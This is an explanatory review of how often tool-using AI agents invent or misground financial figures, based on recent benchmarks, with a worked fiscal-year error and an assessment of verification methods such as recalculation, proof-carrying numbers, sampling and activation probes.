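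Remedies that work with one set of tools may fail with another. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under a different name. Llama 3.1 8B then chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in 50.4% of cases, up from 22.7%. The rates for four recent strong models rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. Five published remedies reduced errors by about 8 percentage points on average with the tools used to tune them, but none lowered the average error rate across all six versions of the tools.

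The researchers found a likely cause by asking models for a tool call without showing them any tools. The models tended to produce the same name each time, and they made more errors when the real tool had a different name. A bank that changes data vendors would therefore have to retest its agent, even if the new tools do the same job.

### How an early error travels

In a longer analysis, each step builds on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to forecast the invented company's operating income, assuming that revenue keeps growing at the latest rate and the margin stays the same. Because of a mismatch in how the database labels fiscal years, the agent treats fiscal 2023 as the latest year instead of fiscal 2024.

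| Amounts in millions | Correct year | One year too early |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue | 520 | 480 |
| Growth over the previous year | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Operating margin | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Operating income, one year ahead | 56 | 72 |
| Operating income, two years ahead | 61 | 86 |

The agent starts with revenue that is 7.7% too low, but its forecast is 28% too high for the first year and 42% too high for the second, because the growth rate and the margin also come from the wrong year. Every later calculation is correct and every input comes from the company's accounts, so the forecast is a grounded error that rechecking the last multiplication won't reveal.

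Professional financial models can link thousands of spreadsheet cells in this way. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) notes that an error of one percentage point in the discount rate, which converts future cash into present value, can change a company's estimated value by hundreds of millions of dollars. For example, if a business will generate $100 million next year and 2% more each year after that, its value is $100 million / (0.08 − 0.02) = $1,667 million at a discount rate of 8%, but $2,000 million at 7%.

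Krumdick and colleagues had agents and human experts build ten such models from scratch, and other experts graded them. The humans averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. Using data from the wrong fiscal period could disqualify a spreadsheet outright. The agents extracted information well and took about an hour or less per model, compared with 18 hours for the humans. But the graders thought six of Opus 4.6's ten models would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the humans'. Ten tasks are too few for a firm ranking, and GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of them.

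### How often agents hallucinate

*AgenticFinBench* covers a broader range of work, with 230 real requests and 18 agent configurations. Its audit counts a claim as hallucinated if nothing in the trace supports it and outside evidence refutes it. Depending on the configuration, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI had the lowest hallucination rate, at two of 230 responses. Seed-2.1-pro in Trae Work had the highest, though its incomplete trace may have inflated the figure. Among agents with complete traces, the highest rate was 41.7%.

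The same model could perform very differently in different harnesses. The table covers the three models that ran in several harnesses. "True but unsupported" is the share of claims that the auditor confirmed but could not find in the trace.

| Model | Harness | Median tool calls | Responses with no recorded call | True but unsupported claims | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
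| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pi | 19.5 | 15.2% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 7 | 7.0% | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DSH | 15 | 23.9% | 35.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pi | 3 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex CLI | 0 | 56.5% | 17.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code CLI | 7 | 9.6% | 26.1% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | DSH | 1 | 33.0% | 46.9% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex CLI | 75 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 13.0% |
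| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | WorkBuddy | 22 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DSH | 24 | 6.1% | 17.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Pi | 20 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 41.7% |

No harness was best for every model. Pi had the lowest hallucination rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but the highest for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's responses in Pi were also unusually long. More tool calls did not reliably mean fewer hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra made a median of three calls, while DeepSeek in Pi made 20.

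These differences don't show which feature of a harness matters, because the instructions, tools and settings changed together. In DSH, for example, the DeepSeek agent received only the question and the default instructions, while in Pi it also had instructions to search when needed and cite its sources. For the three models that ran in Codex CLI, Pi and DSH, the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true but unsupported claims, and the model for 8.8%. For the overall quality score, the model mattered slightly more than the harness.

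Hallucinations were more common on complex questions. The benchmark has four levels, from direct retrieval ("Are the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ two different ETFs?") to research and decision design, such as valuing the Chinese food company Haitian. Averaged over the 18 configurations, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 12.2% at the lowest level to 19.6% at the highest. The lowest level has only ten questions, but 16 of the 18 configurations also had higher rates on the upper two levels combined than on the lower two. Complex questions probably lead to longer answers, so some of the rise may come from answers containing more claims rather than from a higher error rate per claim.

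### Skipped, contradicted and copied evidence

In the table, Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex CLI had no recorded tool call in 56.5% of its responses, which probably overstates how often it skipped the lookup. A response written without any lookup should contain no claim that the trace supports. For GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, 7.0% of responses had no recorded call and 7.0% had no supported claim. For Opus, only 8.3% had no supported claim. Opus ran in Codex CLI through an adapter that translated between OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and the records may have missed many of its calls.

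Opus in DSH is a clearer case. It made no recorded tool call in 33.0% of responses, and 58.7% of responses contained no supported claim. It also hallucinated in twice as many responses as in Pi.

Agents often skip the lookup on easy questions. About 36% of claims on the two simpler levels were true but unsupported, compared with 16% and 13% on the two harder ones. Skipping the lookup may do little harm when a user asks what "cost of capital" means, but it is risky when the user asks for a share price, which changes daily.

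The risk also depends on the agent. About 16% of GPT-6 Astra's claims had no support in the trace, but only 0.2% of the unsupported claims whose truth the auditor could determine were false. DeepSeek in Pi made unsupported claims much less often (3.5%), but 29.5% of those the auditor could settle were false. Missing support is therefore a much stronger sign of error in DeepSeek's answers than in Astra's, although users can't trace an unsupported claim to a source in either case.

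An agent can also contradict evidence it has retrieved. In the Pop Mart example, Kimi K3 reported a gain of 16.6% although its trace implied a loss of about 17%. The two percentages are so close in size that the agent may have dropped a minus sign. Checking that it had retrieved relevant data would not have caught the error.

Other errors come from the source, like the inflation figure that a DeepSeek agent copied from reading notes. Hallucinations outnumbered these copied errors by more than five to one (about 1,270 to 231, calculated from the published rates). In Kim and Huang's database test, by contrast, most of the remaining errors were real figures for the wrong period or metric.

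The tasks largely explain this difference. A long analysis contains many statements that no tool returned, while a database lookup asks for a single stored value. The audit also leaves out true figures for the wrong year. The balance between copied errors and hallucinations varies between agents. Opus in Claude Code CLI made 40 copied errors and about 51 hallucinations, so even a perfect check against its trace would have missed the copied errors, which were nearly half of its known false claims.

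### Whether financial data improves grounding

Responses contained a higher share of supported claims when the agent had used financial data from a data tool, a code library, or an official or financial website. This was true in all 18 configurations. After adjusting for configuration and type of request, *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou et al.) estimated the difference at 26.3 percentage points overall and 8.3 points among responses in which the agent had retrieved something.

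Neither figure shows that financial tools cause better grounding. The 26.3-point difference includes responses for which the agent retrieved nothing, which could hardly contain any supported claims. The 8.3-point difference avoids this problem, but the agents still chose when to fetch financial data. An agent is more likely to fetch it for a question about Pop Mart's share price than for one about how interest rates affect property funds, and a price is easier to support than an explanation. The adjustment uses only eight broad types of request, so questions of the same type still differ in this way. The two groups of responses could therefore differ by 8 points even if the data had no effect.

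Better grounding also doesn't necessarily reduce wrong numbers, since an error copied from a source counts as grounded. DeepSeek hallucinated in 27.4% of responses in WorkBuddy, where it had built-in finance tools, and in 13.0% in Codex CLI, where it had none on record. This comparison has the same weakness, because the two harnesses also differed in other ways.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

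Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* has the most recent scores for financial agents. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 of the test with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The top scores were close, with the fifteenth-place model at 65.00%.

A score of 69.47% can reflect several kinds of failure, so the missing 30.53% isn't the share of answers that contained invented figures. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), which describes the previous version of the benchmark, each question has several weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, while other answers can earn partial credit. An invented revenue figure, a real one from the wrong year and a failure to finish within two hours can all score zero. Other answers lose points for omitting something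 a skilled analyst would have mentioned.

Scores also depend on the type of work. In version 2, the best model scored 81.8% on general quantitative questions, but no model scored above 34.5% on financial modeling, where an early error can affect the most later steps.

A good score doesn't rule out hallucinations either, because a grader working from a list of checks may never look at figures the list doesn't cover. In AgenticFinBench, DeepSeek in Pi ranked first when graders used only the question-specific criteria, but it fell to fourth after the claim audit lowered its score by 7.58 points.

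Five models appear both on the current leaderboard and in AgenticFinBench's Codex CLI runs.

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 accuracy | Responses with a hallucination, AgenticFinBench | Claims per response, AgenticFinBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | 13.5% | 49 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.43% | 13.0% | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.82% | 2.6% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.43% | 0.9% | 32 |
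| GPT-6 Luna | 56.84% | 1.7% | 28 |

The two most accurate models hallucinated in far more of their responses than the other three. The tests used different questions and harnesses, and five models are too few to establish a general pattern. Length may explain the difference, since an answer with more claims can satisfy more of a grader's checks but also has more chances to include a false figure. A bank that chose Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra for its 7-point lead in accuracy could show its customers more invented numbers.

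## Checking a number before it is shown

A bank can add a checker, a program that examines each of the agent's answers before a customer sees it and then lets it through, corrects it or holds it back. The claim audit in AgenticFinBench makes similar checks, but only afterwards, to score the answers.

A checker can compare each claim with the source documents and redo the calculations. It can mark a figure as verified only if the figure matches a stored value. It can ask the model the same question several times and treat answers that vary as unreliable. Or it can use the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is wrong.

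The table applies these checks to three wrong answers about the invented company, whose operating margin rose by 1.5 percentage points in fiscal 2023.

| Check | Made-up margins (14.2% to 15.1%) | Arithmetic slip (60 / 480 = 13.0%) | Wrong years (a fall of 2.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the data the model fetched, and recalculate | Caught | Caught | Passes |
| Match each figure to a stored value | Caught | Caught, but the correct 12.5% fails too if the database stores no ratios | Inputs pass |
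| Ask again and compare | Caught if the made-up figures vary | Caught if the slip varies | Passes |
| Read the model's internal activity | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Probably passes |

The wrong-year answer passes the check because the database stores the figures for the year to March 2024 under "2023", and the model calculated correctly with them. If the checker asks again, the model sends the same query. The model's internal activity is also unlikely to show signs of uncertainty, because nothing the model received indicates that the label means a different year. To catch the error, a checker has to work out that the question concerns April 2022 to March 2023 and look up the figures for those dates itself.

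### Recalculating claims from the source

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, combined a search program, a checker and a rewriting step. If an answer gave the company's fiscal 2023 margin as 13.0%, the system would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The search program finds passages and tables in the filings. It keeps each table's column headers with its rows, so the figures don't lose their years.
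2. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and sorts them into six types, such as numerical, temporal and computational. The margin is a computational claim, so the checker picks one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs in the table and recalculates. It gets 12.5%, and since 13.0% lies outside the permitted difference of 0.5%, it marks the claim as contradicted.
3. The system replaces the claim with a corrected one that cites the table cells. If three or more claims in an answer fail, it writes the whole answer again.

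For an ordinary number, the checker looks for a table cell with the same value, unit, period and company. It marks claims as unverifiable if it finds no relevant evidence, and the system rewrites those claims too. The checker is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,200 examples.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on FinQA, FinanceBench and TAT-QA, another set of questions about financial reports. Their hallucination rate is the share of claims that the source contradicts or doesn't confirm, so it includes some true statements. The rate averaged 4.1% over the three datasets, 78% lower than GPT-4o's rate with written reasoning. Part of that gain came from better search, so they also gave the same search program to the comparison systems, including Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the passages they retrieve. The table shows the results on FinQA.

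| System | Hallucinated claims | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original search | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o, FinGround's search | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| Self-RAG, FinGround's search | 13.7% | 73.5% |
| CRAG, FinGround's search | 14.9% | 72.1% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |

When FinGround and GPT-4o had equal search, FinGround's hallucination rate was 68% lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was slightly lower too. About a quarter of FinGround's answers were wrong, although only 3.6% of its claims lacked support in the source. Many of the remaining errors are probably grounded errors, in which every claim matches the retrieved text but the answer uses the wrong row or year.

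The checker is also less reliable at catching small errors. In a separate test, it found 90.2% of all hallucinated claims but only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the true one. A company's figures for neighboring years are often that close.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, designed a check that can catch a wrong year. A language model reads the question and proposes the metric, period, unit and inputs. A program then looks for XBRL facts in the filing that match on all these points, and takes the values from the filing instead of the answer. The formula also has to come from somewhere other than the answer, such as the question itself, the filing's own record of which items add up to a total, or a list of standard definitions. The answer passes if

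|recalculated value − stated value| ≤ τ,

where τ is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports. For the invented company, the program would find 60 and 480 million for the year to March 2023 and 44 and 400 million for the year before, get a rise of 1.5 points, and reject the fall of 2.5. This works only if the language model interprets "fiscal 2023" correctly. If it makes the same mistake as the answering model, the check will approve the wrong answer.

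Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions about totals in company accounts. Of Qwen3-30B's answers, VeriFin accepted 304 that were right and none that were wrong, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 that were right and 87 that were wrong. The test suits VeriFin unusually well, because they built the questions from the same filed relationships that VeriFin uses to check answers.

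Recalculation alone would catch few of the errors that agents make. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 190 wrong answers by financial agents in a Snorkel dataset. The model attributed only two to arithmetic or sign errors, and 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. It attributed just three to wrong or outdated periods, but the separate category for figures that can't be compared also includes mismatched years, as when one agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. No person checked the classifications, so the exact counts are uncertain.

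### Tying a displayed figure to a stored value

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) puts the check in the software that displays the answer. When the model requests data, the database returns each value with an identifier, a date, a unit, and the name of the country or company. The model has to write the number inside a tag that contains the identifier. The display software uses the identifier to look up the stored value and compares it with the number the model wrote. The user sees a verification mark if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

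Since the display software adds the marks, a model can't fake one by typing a tick. The developer decides how closely the numbers must match. In one example, the stored growth rate of the Philippine economy was 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the software showed a warning because the rule required an exact match. A rounding rule would have accepted the number. It compares the two values after rounding both to d decimal places:

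round_d(displayed) = round_d(stored)

Solatorio, of the World Bank, proves that a number receives a mark only if it matches a stored value under the chosen rule. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. A model could write that the invented company's revenue in fiscal 2023 was 520 million and tag the figure with the record for fiscal 2024. The mark would still appear, because the values match. A user who opened the details behind the mark might notice the date, but in the worked example the database labels the fiscal 2024 record "2023".

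The method doesn't yet cover calculated values, so a correctly calculated margin would have no mark. It also relies on the model to tag its numbers. Solatorio reports that early experiments suggest models can do this reasonably well, but gives no measured rate.

Rajpurohit and colleagues used a similar rule in FinVeriQA, the system that once reported AMD's revenue as NVIDIA's. A small model called Laya selects the programs to handle each question. Python code does the calculations and saves each result as a note, and Mistral-7B writes the answer from the notes. A validator then rejects the draft if it contains a number that isn't in the notes or cites a source that doesn't exist. After two rejected drafts, the system fills in a fixed template instead.

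They tested most of the parts separately.

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 60 questions | Laya chose the right route for 85%, Mistral-7B for 52% |
| Retrieval | 50 questions about filings | A right passage was among the first five for 76% |
| Arithmetic | 100 calculations | Python got 100% right, Ministral 3 8B 72%, Mistral-7B 29% |
| Tool connection through MCP | 98 software tests | All passed, but they tested functions such as refusing to give investment advice, not the accuracy of figures |
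| Agents working together | 2 live questions | Both answers passed the validator, and both described the wrong company |

GPT-5 got 49 of the first 50 calculations right, so there is less reason to move arithmetic into code for strong models than for Mistral-7B.

Other parts were still planned or not fully connected. The agents didn't yet use the retrieval program or the XBRL figures. The validator didn't check whether a note belonged to the company in the question, so it passed both live answers even though their figures belonged to AMD.

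To study this kind of failure, Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 questions with passages from company filings and changed the key figure in each passage by 18% or 27%. All of Mistral-7B's answers were then wrong. A check against the altered passage, similar to FinVeriQA's validator, flagged 35% of them. A check against the original passage flagged 77% and missed the rest because it accepted any figure that appeared somewhere in that passage. This second check would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers gave it a passage they knew contained the right figure.

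### Asking again, and reading the model's internal activity

Repeated sampling also failed to detect the errors caused by the altered passages. Rajpurohit and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer each question five times. Its answers agreed with each other 55% of the time when it was given the original passages and 59% when it was given the altered ones, while accuracy fell from 50% to zero. Agreement didn't fall because the model kept using the same wrong figure.

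Models can also repeat an error when the source is correct. Wang had three small models answer about 6,100 FinQA questions, compared each answer with eight reruns, and called it confident if all eight agreed with it. Two numbers counted as the same if they were within 2% of each other, even if one was a percentage and the other a decimal.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
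| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Wrong answers that all reruns repeated, share of all questions | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Ranking score on confident answers: best output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Ranking score on confident answers: probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

More than 60% of Qwen's wrong answers were unanimous, so a checker that looked only for disagreement would have missed them. It would have missed only about 13% of Llama's, because Llama's answers varied more. Repeated sampling is least useful for models that make their mistakes most consistently, and it requires eight extra answers per question.

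Wang's alternative is a probe, a small statistical model that reads the numbers inside the language model as it writes. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the probe averages the activity over all the words of the answer. This gives a vector *h*, from which it calculates a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right. Wang fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on answers already marked right or wrong and tested the probe on answers about other documents. Calculating the score adds almost no computation to producing an answer.

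The ranking score in the table, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. The output signals are measures of confidence that are easier to obtain, such as the probabilities of the words in the answer or the model's response when asked whether its answer is true. On confident answers, these signals were only slightly better than chance, and the probe was clearly better. But in a pilot, a probe on a network with random weights scored 0.625, because some features of the text correlate with errors. The probe's 0.70 to 0.77 is a moderate improvement over that score.

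The probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 on sign errors and 0.66 to 0.76 on selection errors, in which the model's working is missing at least one correct input. Selection errors include wrong years, but Wang didn't separate those from wrong line items, so it is unclear how many wrong years a probe would find.

A probe also works less well on a dataset it wasn't trained on. When Wang trained one on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its score fell by 0.07 to 0.16, typically to below that of the output signals. And a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, so a bank can use one on a model it runs itself but not on a commercial model it reaches over the internet.

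### Which errors detectors miss

Many developers ask a second language model whether the source supports an answer. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests such detectors with a dataset of questions about financial documents, each with a right or a hallucinated answer. Ji and colleagues started with short passages, had people validate the examples, and then added surrounding text. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that the passages come from four kinds of SEC filing, that the longest inputs have about 30,000 tokens, and that the evidence can be at the beginning, middle or end. Ji and colleagues found that models without special training had severe difficulty detecting hallucinations in long inputs, and that fine-tuning on PHANTOM was a promising remedy.

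A detector can do well on PHANTOM without reading the source, because the hallucinated answers are longer. Chen and colleagues found that hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and right answers 35.0. Every hallucinated answer has at least 28 words, while at least half of the right ones have 25 or fewer. A program that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore be correct at least 75% of the time on this dataset.

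Most of the original hallucinations also belong to one broad type, misrepresentation of the source. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to generate new ones of nine types, with about 454 attempts at each, and separately confirmed which attempts had produced a hallucination. They then ran a detector based on a language model. The table shows how often it classed a confirmed hallucination as correct.

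| Type of hallucination | Missed |
|---|---|
| General, in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| Drift from the instructions | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% |
| Wrong company or other entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong or invented regulatory requirement | 5.3% |

The detector was good at spotting a changed number in an otherwise correct answer, but it did worse on answers that differed more from the correct one. Source length made no difference in this test.

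The low rate for wrong periods offers only limited reassurance. The detector was given the right filing, so an answer with a wrong date would normally conflict with the text. If a database had supplied the wrong year's figures under the expected label, the detector would find no such conflict. The paper's results for this error type are also inconsistent, since another table reports 100% accuracy for the same detector on wrong dates and periods.

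Overall, the detector was correct on 80.2% of the answers. A program that flagged every answer would have scored about 89%, because that share of the answers were confirmed hallucinations, but it would be useless because it would also reject every right answer. Based on the published figures, the detector wrongly flagged only about a dozen of the roughly 430 right answers, so nearly all its mistakes were missed hallucinations.

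Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's instructions so that it decides whether an answer is hallucinated before naming the type of hallucination. Accuracy rose to 95.6%. Under the new instructions, however, the detector compares the answer with the correct answer as well as with the source. A bank has no correct answer to supply, so the 95.6% doesn't show how well the detector would work in practice.

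### False alarms, and what happens to a flagged number

Flagging more answers catches more errors but also holds back more right answers. In Wang's results for Qwen's confident answers on FinQA, about 230 of every 1,000 were wrong. If a reviewer checks the 50 that the probe rates as most suspicious, about 40 will be wrong and 10 right. If she checks the top 300, she will find about 135 wrong answers, but she will also read about 165 right ones and still miss nearly 100 errors.

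The balance also depends on how many figures are wrong to begin with. If a share p of figures is wrong, and a checker flags a share r of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones, then the share of flags that point to a real error is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose a checker flags 90% of wrong figures and 6% of right ones, which is roughly what Guo and colleagues report for FinGround. If a quarter of all figures are wrong, 83% of the flags will be justified, but if 1% are wrong, only 13% will be. A better model or data source therefore makes the same checker's warnings less reliable, and users may start to ignore them. But in a four-week trial of FinGround, 24 financial analysts overrode about the same share of flags each week.

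Words such as "approximately" accounted for 52% of FinGround's false alarms, and figures that a company had later restated accounted for another 31%. When a figure has been restated, the checker finds two different values for the same year, both from real filings.

Strict checks against filings can also reject right answers. In one of Hall and colleagues' tests, VeriFin checked 600 answers, 92 of them wrong. It abstained on 1.2% of the answers and was correct in 92.2% of its other verdicts. It accepted no wrong answers, so all its mistakes were rejections of right ones, about 46 out of 508. Language models used as judges can be less accurate. On the same dataset of company totals, Guan and colleagues found that one such judge was correct in only 58.0% of its decisions and tended to reject right answers, while their own system was correct in 97.0%.

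A checker that only flags or blocks answers turns a wrong number into a warning or a refusal. To get the right number, the system has to try again. Guo and colleagues tested both approaches by running FinGround with and without its rewriting step. On FinQA, accuracy was 70.2% when the system removed claims that failed the check and 75.1% when it rewrote them. GPT-4o with the same search program and no checker got 75.8%, so the checker did not make more answers right, though it made them much better supported. If FinGround started with similar answers, removing claims lowered its accuracy by more than five points, so some of the removed claims must have been right. Rewriting then recovered about as many right answers as removal had lost.

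Rewriting also introduced errors in 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. One answer gave the improvement in a company's operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. The system changed this to 1.2 points, but the figures in the filing give 1.1. The published hallucination rates may not count such errors, because they are identical with and without rewriting on all three datasets.

Guan and colleagues' system, FinVerify, accepts or rejects answers without rewriting them, and abstains when it lacks evidence. Before any check, 46.8% of the agents' answers in the Snorkel dataset were right. Of the answers FinVerify accepted, 76.7% were right, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. The improvement came entirely from holding answers back.
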